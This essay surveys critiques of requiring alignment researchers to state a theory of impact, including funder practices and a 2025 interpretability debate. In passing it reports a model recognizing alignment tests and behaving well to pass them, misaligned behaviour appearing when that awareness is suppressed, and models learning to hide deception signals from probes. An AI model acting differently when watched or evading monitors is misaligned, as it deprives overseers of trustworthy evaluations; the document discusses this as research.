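# Critiques of requiring alignment researchers to state a theory of impact

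## What it means to require a theory of impact

A theory of impact, often called a theory of change, is an account of the steps by which a piece of research should lead to a good outcome. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, funders, training programmes and senior researchers often want such an account before they give money, a place or their approval. An impact requirement is a rule or strong expectation of this kind. Critics say it screens out exploratory science, rewards narrow or fashionable work, invites people to rationalize what they already wanted to do, and gives funders too much power. Defenders reply that research nobody questions drifts toward prestige, irrelevance, or making AI more capable without making it safer.

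The word "require" covers rules that differ a great deal, and an argument that damages one of them can leave another untouched.

### Who does the work, who pays, and why they ask

Alignment research ranges from training methods in daily commercial use to mathematics about hypothetical agents. AI companies fund much of it. In the 2025 edition of its annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on adjusting trained models by optimizing their output. Many other agendas are far smaller.

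Outside the companies, much of the money is philanthropic. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main track of $10–20 million for its 2026 round, with six people recommending grants. Schmidt Sciences offered awards of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to above $5 million, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Philanthropists also pay for training. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* (2024) records two grants totalling $3,382,029 to MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors.

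A funder who requires a theory of impact asks alignment researchers to explain how their project would make a disaster less likely. Funders ask for this reasoning because they can't measure the result the way a funder of cancer research can eventually count patients. If the disaster never comes, nobody will know which project helped, and a project can accumulate papers and citations without having helped.

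Requiring a theory of impact is also partly a way to check whether a project will help at all, since a project may do harm while looking like a success. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, pointed out that a researcher can improve a safety metric simply by making the model better at everything. For example, a model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, but greater accuracy is a gain in capability, and they considered the effect of such gains on safety mixed.

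### An interpretability project, link by link

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Suppose a researcher wants to build a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) and flags when the model is deceiving its user. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) makes a brief case for this sort of work, claiming that researchers can quickly develop monitoring and control tools with measurable effects on real problems, such as detecting hidden goals. In a neighbouring entry, Arb Research adds the step of running cheap monitors on deployed systems. Written out in full, the theory of impact has at least seven steps.

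1. When the model deceives, its activations differ in some regular way from when it is honest. The researcher can test this. She collects examples of both, trains the probe on some and measures its accuracy on the rest.
2. The probe responds to deception, and not to something that happened to accompany it in the examples, such as a particular topic or a role-play prompt. She can test this too, with more labour, on examples from settings unlike the ones she trained on.
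3. The probe catches cases that cheaper methods miss, for instance reading the model's answers or its written reasoning. She can run the comparison, and she may well lose it: Open Philanthropy remarked in 2025 that people had found few instances where interpretability beat methods that treat the model as a black box.
4. The probe keeps working on later and more capable models, including models that have learned to hide the signal. She can test this in part. She can try a series of existing models, and she can train one to evade the probe, but she cannot try models that nobody has built.
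5. A developer runs the probe on a system in real use. She can measure its running cost and its rate of false alarms, which bear on the developer's decision. The decision itself is out of her hands.
6. When the alarm sounds, someone with authority investigates and repairs or withdraws the model, rather than training it until the alarm goes quiet. She cannot test this.
7. The repair or withdrawal prevents harm that every other safeguard would have let through. Nobody can test this beforehand, and perhaps nobody can afterwards.

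The testable links come early and concern whether the probe is any good. The later links, which connect a good probe to a safer world, depend mostly on other people. If each link holds with probability 0.8 given the ones before it, all seven hold with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 0.6 per link, the probability is under 3%. A reviewer can therefore find every step more likely than not and still expect the project to prevent nothing, although a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth funding. Interpretability researchers have publicly debated since December 2025 how much this kind of reasoning should determine what they work on.

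A single chain also leaves out some real benefits. Drawing on safety engineering, Hendrycks and Mazeika called it "simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly". They argued that accidents in complex systems come from many interacting factors, and that demanding a direct link from a piece of work to a specific failure assumes that causes follow a linear sequence. Even if the probe never catches a deceptive model, it may make monitoring easier for the next team or provide a benchmark that draws other people in. A theory of impact can include such diffuse effects, but they are easier to claim and harder to test than the early links of the chain.

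### From a habit of mind to a ground for refusal

The mildest version of the requirement is that a researcher should have a theory of impact in mind when she picks a project. She doesn't have to write it down, and at most a supervisor might ask her over lunch why she chose that project.

A stricter version requires her to *write it down*, as some public science funders have required of whole disciplines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, required applicants to describe "your organization's plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing". The fund asked for one to three sentences, allowed 1,000 characters, and told applicants that a very short explanation was fine. The form set no standard that the answer had to meet, so the requirement was light, at least on paper. The form does not show how the fund's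 evaluators used the answers.

Another form of the requirement is *ranking*, where a better theory improves applicants' chances but a poor one doesn't necessarily rule them out. For example, the managers of the ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk, write in *Our grantmaking process* that they are most excited about "projects and people with a clear theory of change", but will still support projects they consider sufficiently positive, "even if the case for impact is more vague".

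MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for its summer cohort of that year, required each scholar to describe a plausible threat from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The scholar then had to give a "theory of change for how your project might plausibly contribute to reducing the risk", along with the main ways the project might fail. MATS expected the plan to run to two to five pages and take five to eight hours. Of the 100 points available, 20 went to the threat, 40 to the theory of change and 40 to the planned activities and outputs. The criteria for the theory of change included naming key assumptions and uncertainties, so a scholar could earn credit for admitting a weak link. The exercise was also partly practice in persuasion. MATS modelled it on its idea of an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker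 to which scholars could apply afterwards, and wanted them to learn to explain their work "in a way that appeals to funders".

MATS told scholars that their mentor's assessment, rather than the score, remained the primary measure for deciding who stayed on, though mentors would see the plan and take it into account. Alumni of the programme had graded the previous winter cohort's plans, and MATS reported a median of 76 out of 100. MATS (2026) describes the process more loosely, writing that the first of two milestones has "in the past" been a project proposal or research plan. It awards extensions of 6 to 12 months based on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension. It has not published how much that decision depends on the theory of change.

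The strictest version is *refusal*, in which a funder rejects any project without a theory of impact. The closest wording comes from Longview, a grantmaker whose Emerging Challenges Fund pools money from donors who do not investigate the recipients themselves. Longview considers two additional tests for grants from this fund, one of which is "Does the project have a legible theory of change?" *Legible* means easy for an outsider to understand and assess, so a researcher could have a correct theory, write it down at length, and still fail the test. However, "consider" is weaker than "insist on", so the wording alone does not show that Longview rejects every project that fails.

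### Larger units than the project, and later dates than the application

Any of these versions can apply to each project or to something bigger, such as a research area. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy supplied most of the theory itself. It was concerned that AI agents near human level might acquire goals that conflict with their developers' goals, and that safety techniques might fail once AI far exceeds human ability. It then listed 21 research areas and warned applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. A researcher working in a listed area could rely on the funder's argument for that area and concentrate on her own part. The funder also admitted that the list favored areas its evaluators already knew, so a researcher working outside the list had less of the argument made for her.

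The link to risk can be looser still. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) welcomes proposals that match none of its listed questions if they "clearly advance the underlying scientific objective of the relevant section". An applicant can meet that standard with an argument about science and leave the argument about impact to Schmidt Sciences. Likewise, MATS has published a theory of impact for its training programme as a whole. That theory depends on supplying trained safety researchers, so a scholar whose project fails may still count as a success.

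The *Shallow Review* applies the question to whole agendas and gives a theory of change for most of them, often in the reviewers' own summary. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all of them, and admits that it tried to include early-stage work but "mostly capture[d] legible work on legible problems". For the agenda with more than 500 staff, the theory of change is a series of about ten assumptions, including that models find it hard to deceive without practice and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. No company will stop that work because the series looks fragile. The review is a reference work and imposes no requirements, but its format suggests that the question has become ordinary.

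Requirements also differ in when researchers must state their theory of impact. In an application, the theory is a forecast. The "x-risk sheets" that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 (x-risk is short for existential risk) were a tool for analysing research papers, and the filled-in examples all concern papers that already existed. Each sheet has 15 questions: eight on how the work might make advanced AI safer, six on whether it improves safety more than capability, and an open one at the end. Authors must name a way their work could hasten the danger. No single answer decides whether the work is relevant.

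Two of the examples show how a sheet written after the work is over differs from a forecast. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled actions as moral or immoral to see how AI agents behave. Its sheet records that the team modified a popular software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, a small contribution to capabilities. A forecast would probably have missed that, because the need for speed arose from running the experiments. The other example is a well-known paper on adversarial training, in which researchers train a classifier on inputs that an attacker has deliberately corrupted. Its sheet treats a future AI that games its objective as the same kind of attacker. The comparison may be good, but anybody could have written it afterwards, whatever the paper's original aim.

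Even though a sheet of this kind is written after the research is finished, it is still a forecast about the systems that matter most. The MATS plan fell somewhere between forecast and assessment because, according to MATS's *Program Overview* (2024), scholars wrote it about a month into a ten-week programme, when they might have had some results.

### Trying a critique on each version

A researcher might find a glitch token, a fragment of text that makes a language model produce erratic output, and want to know why it has this effect, without having any safety measure in mind. A critic of impact requirements would argue that nobody can foresee the use of such a finding, and that a funder who requires researchers to state the use in advance will lose valuable discoveries.

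If we accept the premise for now, the argument's force depends on how strict the requirement is. It succeeds against a funder who refuses every project without a legible chain to reduced risk, because the researcher cannot honestly write one. It has some force against a funder who ranks projects, depending on whether the money runs out before reaching hers. It has almost none against a form that only asks for three sentences, because she can write that she does not know how her work will reduce risk and that strange behaviour in models is worth understanding.

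The argument fails when the theory of impact covers a whole portfolio rather than each project. Arb Research has an entry for this kind of work, with the theory that pathological behaviour in language models may be key to understanding how they think and generalize, much as the study of aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage) has helped cognitive science. A funder who believes that can support twenty such researchers without asking any of them to explain the purpose of studying a particular token. The argument also has little force against assessing the work after it is done, because the finding is known by then.

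The objection that researchers will rationalize whatever they want to do is stronger against some versions of the requirement than others. A rationalization is easier to write once the work is over, as the adversarial training sheet suggests. Requiring a theory for the whole portfolio instead of each project does not solve the problem, because a funder can rationalize a favourite agenda as readily as a researcher can a favourite project. The objection is weakest when the theory includes claims that could publicly be shown to be false. For example, the researcher with the probe has said that it will catch deception that cheaper methods miss, and a few months of experiments could show that she was wrong.

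## The dispute among interpretability researchers since December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that over the past year it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it now picks problems by asking what would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and it urged other interpretability researchers to do the same. Responses within three weeks included a talk about Galileo, an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, and a rival vision from OpenAI's Leo Gao.

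The team was choosing its own projects and advising other people on theirs, and nobody in the dispute was applying for a grant. The argument therefore concerns the mildest version of the impact requirement, in which researchers look for a theory of impact out of habit. If the habit alone does damage, a funder who enforces it probably does more. But even if the habit helps researchers, requiring it may still be a bad rule.

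### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which measured a misalignment rate of 0% when it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting that difference while the model ran partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The DeepMind team noted that the subtracted difference might contain some misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seemed to uncover, but doubted that it had.

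The team concluded that a crude tool and a very incomplete understanding had been enough to repair a safety test. It found ambitious work disappointing by comparison, including its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into readable parts. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents in complex environments.

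In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post, Nanda described how the team now selects projects. It starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well and keeps only what lies on the critical path. It narrows that to what interpretability researchers are especially suited to do, then drops whatever can't be studied on today's models. In effect, the team asks for a theory of impact before a project begins.

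The team said it takes this approach because its main priority is that AGI goes well. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five. Its preference for quick feedback doesn't depend entirely on AGI arriving that soon. Even if AGI is 20 years away, the team thinks long-term progress breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers who get feedback along the way move faster.

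The team called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and did not ask anyone to abandon it. Its advice was for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. It did not require a theory of change at the start of every project, and a researcher could follow her curiosity for a fixed period, provided she then looked for a proxy task to check what she found.

The main example does not fit this approach neatly. By the DeepMind team's own account, Lindsey's team takes an interesting question and tries every available tool until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team replied that Lindsey's team has strengths that many readers lack and that justify looser rules. That may be right, but the example is then better evidence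 for using simple tools on safety problems than for choosing each step by its expected impact.

### Ngo's objection

In the comments under the Google DeepMind post, Ngo objected to arguing in terms of theories of change, having the most impact, comparative advantage, and work that pays off in ten years. He expected that such reasoning "itself steers people away from making important scientific contributions". He also offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then making that prediction before they had the theory, and then considering only plans they thought would work within a decade.

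The argument can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Open-ended curiosity often drives the most important scientific contributions.
2. Before such a contribution exists, almost nobody can say by what steps it will do good.
3. Researchers who choose projects by their theory of change favour projects for which they can give one, and so pass over much of the work that leads to these contributions.
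4. Alignment needs such contributions so badly that passing over them costs more than the extra focus gains.
5. Therefore, choosing projects by their theory of change makes alignment research worse.

Ngo stated his premises about curiosity and foresight but left the premise about what alignment needs mostly implicit, and his argument fails without that premise. His two examples are both famous successes, so they cannot show how many equally curious people found nothing.

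Ngo also hinted at a different kind of harm when he mentioned the "sense of scarcity and tension" that a ten-year limit would have caused. This pressure would affect how a researcher thinks, whichever project she picks. If he is right, even the lightest requirement could do harm, because she can feel the pressure without filling in a form. But he gave no evidence for this, and a deadline might just as well help her focus.

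The rest of his comment was about the wider field, and he later stressed that it was not primarily about Nanda's team. He described a generation of safety researchers with "a very marginalist mindset". His examples included evaluations, forecasting, alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour and the policy approach behind SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He felt that most of the field (he had first written "almost the entire field") was in effect trying to write a persuasive memo for politicians, and it looked to him as though everyone had given up.

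### Shah's reply and Ngo's correction

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's wider AGI safety and alignment team, and Nanda's team credited him with holding many of its views before it did. Replying to Ngo under the Google DeepMind post, he wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people really do think incremental work can substantially reduce risk. Shah thought "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should generally favour it. His examples included monitoring a model's written reasoning, controlling models that might be misaligned, and using AI to help people supervise AI. He thought any of these could make the difference in preventing a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know beforehand that it was enough.

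Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" had been a poor choice of word, because it mixed up two things he was sceptical of. He now distinguished:

- work that pays off mainly in political outcomes and does not try to make models more aligned
- engineering approaches to making models more aligned
- scientific approaches to making models more aligned.

Ngo said that the work he had criticized was political, that Shah's examples were almost all engineering, and that he wanted more science. He suggested two signs of a scientific approach. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, researchers will know in advance that it does. He thought most of Shah's examples could have scientific versions, and that people mostly pursue the engineering versions in significant part because of the impact reasoning he was criticizing.

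He placed the DeepMind team's change of direction on the same scale, describing ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, though it might become mostly political in practice. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help developers fix the models, or it could end up providing better evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders.

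This correction makes the original argument more precise but harder to defend. Impact reasoning would clearly harm alignment research if it only moved people from science into lobbying, but if it moves them into engineering, Ngo has to show that the engineering is a poor substitute. Shah also warned that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people would call science, a lot of it academic, and Ngo accepted the point.

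Shah thought the real disagreement was whether this engineering work reduces risk. Ngo thought a contribution has to aim at something principled to be "robustly positive", though he denied believing that everyone dies unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of agents and goals) were about the only areas that seemed robustly good to him. He couldn't tell whether evaluations, almost all governance work, and training models on human feedback were good, bad or neutral on balance. He thought such work might reduce risk, but only by luck.

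Shah replied that almost any action could do net harm, even a donation to a malaria charity, and that engineering work as a whole still substantially reduces expected risk. He would give any reasonable part of the AI safety community, including the scientific part, at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agreed that the scientific part was less likely to. Shah could therefore accept Ngo's claim that incremental work doesn't *reliably* help and still recommend that work.

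Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the probability of catastrophe below 50%. Shah believes that success in complex situations tends to follow a logistic curve. In its standard form, the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x can stand for the overall quality of humanity's efforts. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%. Someone who thinks success and failure are about equally likely should therefore expect many modest improvements to matter, while someone almost certain of catastrophe can more easily dismiss them.

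Shah listed some ways to avoid this conclusion, though he considered them unusual views. One is that the world is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, and nobody knows which. Another is that people can barely tell which actions are improvements. Ngo was unsure whether most safety work helps or harms, which is close to the second view, so his position may be consistent after all. But it then depends on how well people can recognize an improvement, and neither he nor Shah offered evidence about that. Shah was still unsure exactly what Ngo's position was.

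### Quick wins and rare breakthroughs

The DeepMind team had anticipated the criticism that it was giving up breakthroughs for quick wins. In its post, the team considered whether basic science has "heavier tails", meaning that a few undirected discoveries may be valuable enough to outweigh the steadier benefits of focused work, and wrote, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagreed about how much to prioritize basic science, but agreed that ideally some fraction of the field should do it.

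The team answered that too many researchers probably do curiosity-driven science already, because many find it the most appealing kind of work, and that the next researcher should probably move away from it. The team added that working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one.

This reply is sensible, but it depends on how many people do each kind of work, and the team had no count. The team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, although its impression was that most people in the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science. But curiosity-driven science could be popular and still have too few people working on it if grants and jobs go to those who can explain their impact.

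Heavy tails also make past disappointment less informative. Suppose that a focused project always produces 1 unit of benefit, while a basic science project has a 1% chance of producing 200 units and otherwise produces none. The basic science project is worth twice as much on average, but a team that runs ten of them has about a 90% chance of getting nothing, and a field that runs a hundred has about a 37% chance. A few disappointing years would therefore be weak evidence that the team had made a bad bet. The team's technical reasons for pessimism are stronger. For example, parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable other parts, which makes it hard to learn what any one part does.

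### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks completely. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Unlike Ngo, who rejected theories of change, Gao offered one.

Gao compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a few potentially misleading bits of information. He compared understanding the model's mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Understanding the mechanism would matter most when behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, for example if a model might be scheming. He also expected AGI to look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works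 are more likely to know when it will stop working than people who fix a problem by trial and error, who may get no warning.

He agreed with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, and argued that ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can write an explanation of when an internal feature activates, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can also isolate a circuit, the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour persists when they replace everything outside the circuit with average values.

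Gao reported some progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), which had over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had trained new models designed to be easier to interpret instead of interpreting existing ones. He guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models.

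Every existing technique still scored exactly zero on the strictest metrics Gao knew of. He took this to mean that researchers could improve a lot before they ran out of ways to measure progress. A sceptic could take it as a sign of how far away the goal is. Gao admitted that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefits justified the risk.

Gao and the DeepMind team agree that researchers should have a theory of impact and measure progress, but they disagree about what to measure. The team wants to judge ambitious work by whether it helps researchers perform useful tasks. Gao's metrics measure how faithful and complete an explanation is, whether or not anyone can use it yet.

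One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal made sense. The commenter argued that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that were only more reliable, the commenter didn't see why he called the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of the research to continue.

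Another commenter thought pragmatic tools could ultimately achieve less than a deeper understanding of models. Optimizing a model against a signal of bad behaviour encourages it to hide the signal, whereas developers with a deeper understanding might be able to fix the underlying problem. This commenter would call an agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The DeepMind team's limit is also roughly ten years, so the two camps may disagree more about what they expect to have by then than about how long they can wait.

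*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposed combining the two approaches by training an AI assistant to interpret other models. One part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour or answer questions about it. Researchers can check the answers, which should satisfy the DeepMind team, and the training rewards the assistant for understanding the whole model. However, a person learns only what the assistant passes on, which would disappoint anyone who wants people to understand the model themselves.

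### Curiosity, metrics and evidence of payoff

David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to Nanda with a story about Venetian glass. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope with lenses of Murano glass. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then, for no practical reason, he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, encouraged researchers to use their own instruments to ask what it means to think.

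A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long wrestled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added some context to the story, and wrote that he did not mean to recommend spending all our days on "idle random musings". The curiosity-driven research he ended up defending resembles the DeepMind team's exploratory projects, except that he does not ask for a proxy task at the end.

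Bau also thinks researchers should pursue questions about thought, belief and meaning even if there is no practical reason to answer them. The DeepMind team had already acknowledged that theories of change are probably less relevant to people whose goal is scientific understanding, so the two positions are compatible. But a funder whose only purpose is to reduce AI risk would need another reason to pay for Bau's kind of research.

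In May 2026 the blogger Yogesh more directly criticized how the DeepMind team measures success. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, he imagined two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen metric. A project can do well on one and badly on the other. Yogesh worried that when researchers use both, the metric becomes the only progress that is easy to recognize, and what they learned about the model stops counting separately. They also have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against simpler methods that don't, so only research that beats those methods survives.

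Yogesh's example was Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the text could describe structure that isn't there. Yogesh thought the method failed as a source of understanding and might also fail as a safety tool. He advised researchers to commit to judging their work by one of these standards, either understanding or safety.

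The mechanism is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it. A translator that invents thoughts should also fail a good practical test, and Yogesh did not identify a promising line of research that researchers had abandoned because of metrics. The Google DeepMind team also counts a successful prediction as a proxy task. For instance, researchers who believe that a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals can test that understanding by removing the direction and seeing whether the model stops refusing. Yogesh's worry is more serious for insights that don't yet lead to testable predictions. A review of the team's post, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly endorsed the change of direction but warned, as the team itself had, that the more researchers optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal.

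Some evidence suggests that understanding a network can have practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford's website, gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining a network's outputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Later discoveries about the internals of language and vision models helped researchers design better ones, and other interpretability work improved techniques for steering language models.

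These cases are evidence against the claim that interpretability has never led to improvements. Their value for alignment is more ambiguous, because apart from the steering techniques they mostly made AI more capable. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a related worry in reply to Ngo, suggesting that curiosity had helped cause the danger from AI.

### What evidence could settle, and what it could not

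Several of these disagreements are about facts, though some would be very hard to check:

- *Whether important discoveries usually begin without a foreseeable use.* Historians can examine this, provided they also count the curious people who found nothing.
- *Whether thinking about impact makes researchers less original.* A training programme could give comparable groups different instructions and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who received which.
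- *Whether curiosity-driven work is already over-represented.* A survey could show how many people do it, but the right number depends on how valuable it is.
- *Whether people can fully understand a large neural network, and whether today's partial methods will work on later models.* Researchers will learn more about both as they try, possibly too late to change course.
- *Whether engineering work reduces risk on balance.* This is the main factual disagreement between Ngo and Shah, and nobody can observe the world in which that work never happened.

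Other disagreements concern how to act while those facts remain uncertain. Two people could agree that a project has a 10% chance of making things worse and a larger chance of helping, yet one might support it for its expected benefit while the other wants something more robustly positive. Shah suspected that he and Ngo might differ in this way. They also seem to differ on how much it matters to know in advance that a safety method works. Ngo wants a science that provides this knowledge, whereas Shah is willing to rely on methods that might work but lack that assurance.

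The choice between focused work and rare breakthroughs is also partly a decision of this kind. The DeepMind team wants some of the field to pursue basic science, so it disagrees with the critics largely about how much. More evidence about past discoveries would help to answer that, but a funder would still have to decide how long to keep paying for projects that will probably produce nothing.

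## Whether the payoffs of basic science can be foreseen

When Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories, he was repeating an old argument. Scientists and administrators made it for much of the twentieth century, mostly against people who wanted practical results sooner. It runs as follows:

1. When the most valuable research began, nobody foresaw what it would be good for.
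2. A funder with an impact requirement turns down work if nobody can foresee what it will be good for.
3. Therefore, a funder with an impact requirement turns down the most valuable research.

The first premise is a claim about history, and since the 1960s several groups have tried to check it by counting. The second depends on how strict the funder is, as the glitch token example showed. It also depends on whether the researcher had some other use in mind, because that would have satisfied the funder even if nobody foresaw the use the research ended up having.

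### Flexner on curiosity

The classic defence of the first premise is Flexner's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). Flexner ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where scholars had no duties and worked on whatever they liked. He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, for the radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's share was "practically negligible", because he had added the last technical detail to work by James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz. Maxwell had done the essential calculations on electricity and magnetism in 1865, and Hertz had detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888, both without any practical aim.

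Flexner concluded that curiosity, rather than the desire to be useful, had driven most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited people. One of his examples was Paul Ehrlich, who as a student in Strasbourg covered his desk with spots of coloured dye and told his professor he was just trying things. The professor left him alone. Ehrlich's staining methods later became routine in hospital blood tests, and a fellow student used them to tell bacteria apart.

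Some of Flexner's other examples fit his thesis less well. According to him, the mathematicians who discovered the calculus of probability wanted to rationalize gambling. They failed at that but gave insurers and physicists an indispensable tool. They could easily have stated the impact they expected from their research. Their forecast would have been wrong, but a funder who believed it would have paid for the work, and the benefits would have followed anyway. In his example from industry, an improved way of spinning rayon came from an accident when a factory's water supply stopped. This shows that useful discoveries can be surprising, but nobody involved was doing curiosity-driven research.

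Pasteur is a bigger problem for Flexner's argument. Flexner claims that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if the idea of use had "permeated" the minds of Pasteur, Koch, Ehrlich and others. A few paragraphs later, he praises Pasteur for working on diseased grapevines and brewers' problems and for drawing far-reaching theory from them. He also describes how Ehrlich pursued a treatment for syphilis until he had one, and how Banting developed insulin for diabetes. He explains that in these cases others had already accumulated enough useless knowledge to make practical work worthwhile. This position is easier to defend than the one he gave Eastman, but it makes the value of undirected work depend on how much of it already exists.

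Flexner admitted that giving researchers freedom would support "some harmless cranks" and waste money, but he thought the gains from bacteriology alone far exceeded the waste that went into it. He also declined to justify his institute by its practical results, because he thought knowledge needed no such justification. A funder who wants to prevent a disaster can't set practical results aside in this way.

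### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, tried to explain why foresight would fail by imagining a team that has to complete a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the organizer divides the pieces among the helpers and sends them to separate rooms, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one room fit together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each time somebody places a piece, everyone else can look for the next piece that has become possible. Nobody knows the final picture, so nobody can plan the work, and an organizer who gave all the orders would reduce the team to the ability of one person. Scientists coordinate the same way, by reading each other's results.

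On this view, science advances by unpredictable steps and its practical benefits are by-products of those steps, so the benefits are "doubly unpredictable". When asked on a BBC programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, which was then forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with E = mc².

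Polanyi used the anecdote mainly to show that Einstein could not have predicted the bomb in 1905, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence about what people could foresee in 1945, because thousands of people in the United States were already building the bomb in secret and had information that Polanyi and Russell lacked.

Polanyi was arguing against a British movement, partly inspired by Soviet planning, that wanted to direct science towards public welfare. His example of failed planning was a Royal Society survey in 1945 and 1946 that listed neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. He helped to compile the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and reported that the survey had almost no effect on the universities. But the failure of a feeble plan that nobody enforced is weak evidence about what a determined funder could do. Polanyi also accepted that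 scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he excluded the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories from his argument.

Polanyi's argument applies only partly to impact requirements, because an applicant who has to state a theory of impact still chooses her own problem and reads everyone else's results. He also wanted established scientists to judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and to move money towards subjects where good work was appearing. He objected to judging work by a purpose outside science.

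Helpers who work on their own initiative may well finish the whole puzzle sooner than helpers under orders. But a funder who cares about only one corner can't tell from this when someone will get to it.

### Old theorems and hot springs

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or seemed likely to for many years. The mathematics that would prove him wrong already existed. Pierre de Fermat had stated a theorem about remainders in 1640, and Leonhard Euler had published a more general version in 1763. According to Euler's theorem, if m and n have no common factor greater than 1, then m raised to the power φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, where φ(n) is the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that share no such factor with n.

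In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used this kind of number theory to design a cipher with a public encryption key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented essentially the same system independently in 1977, and it became known as RSA.

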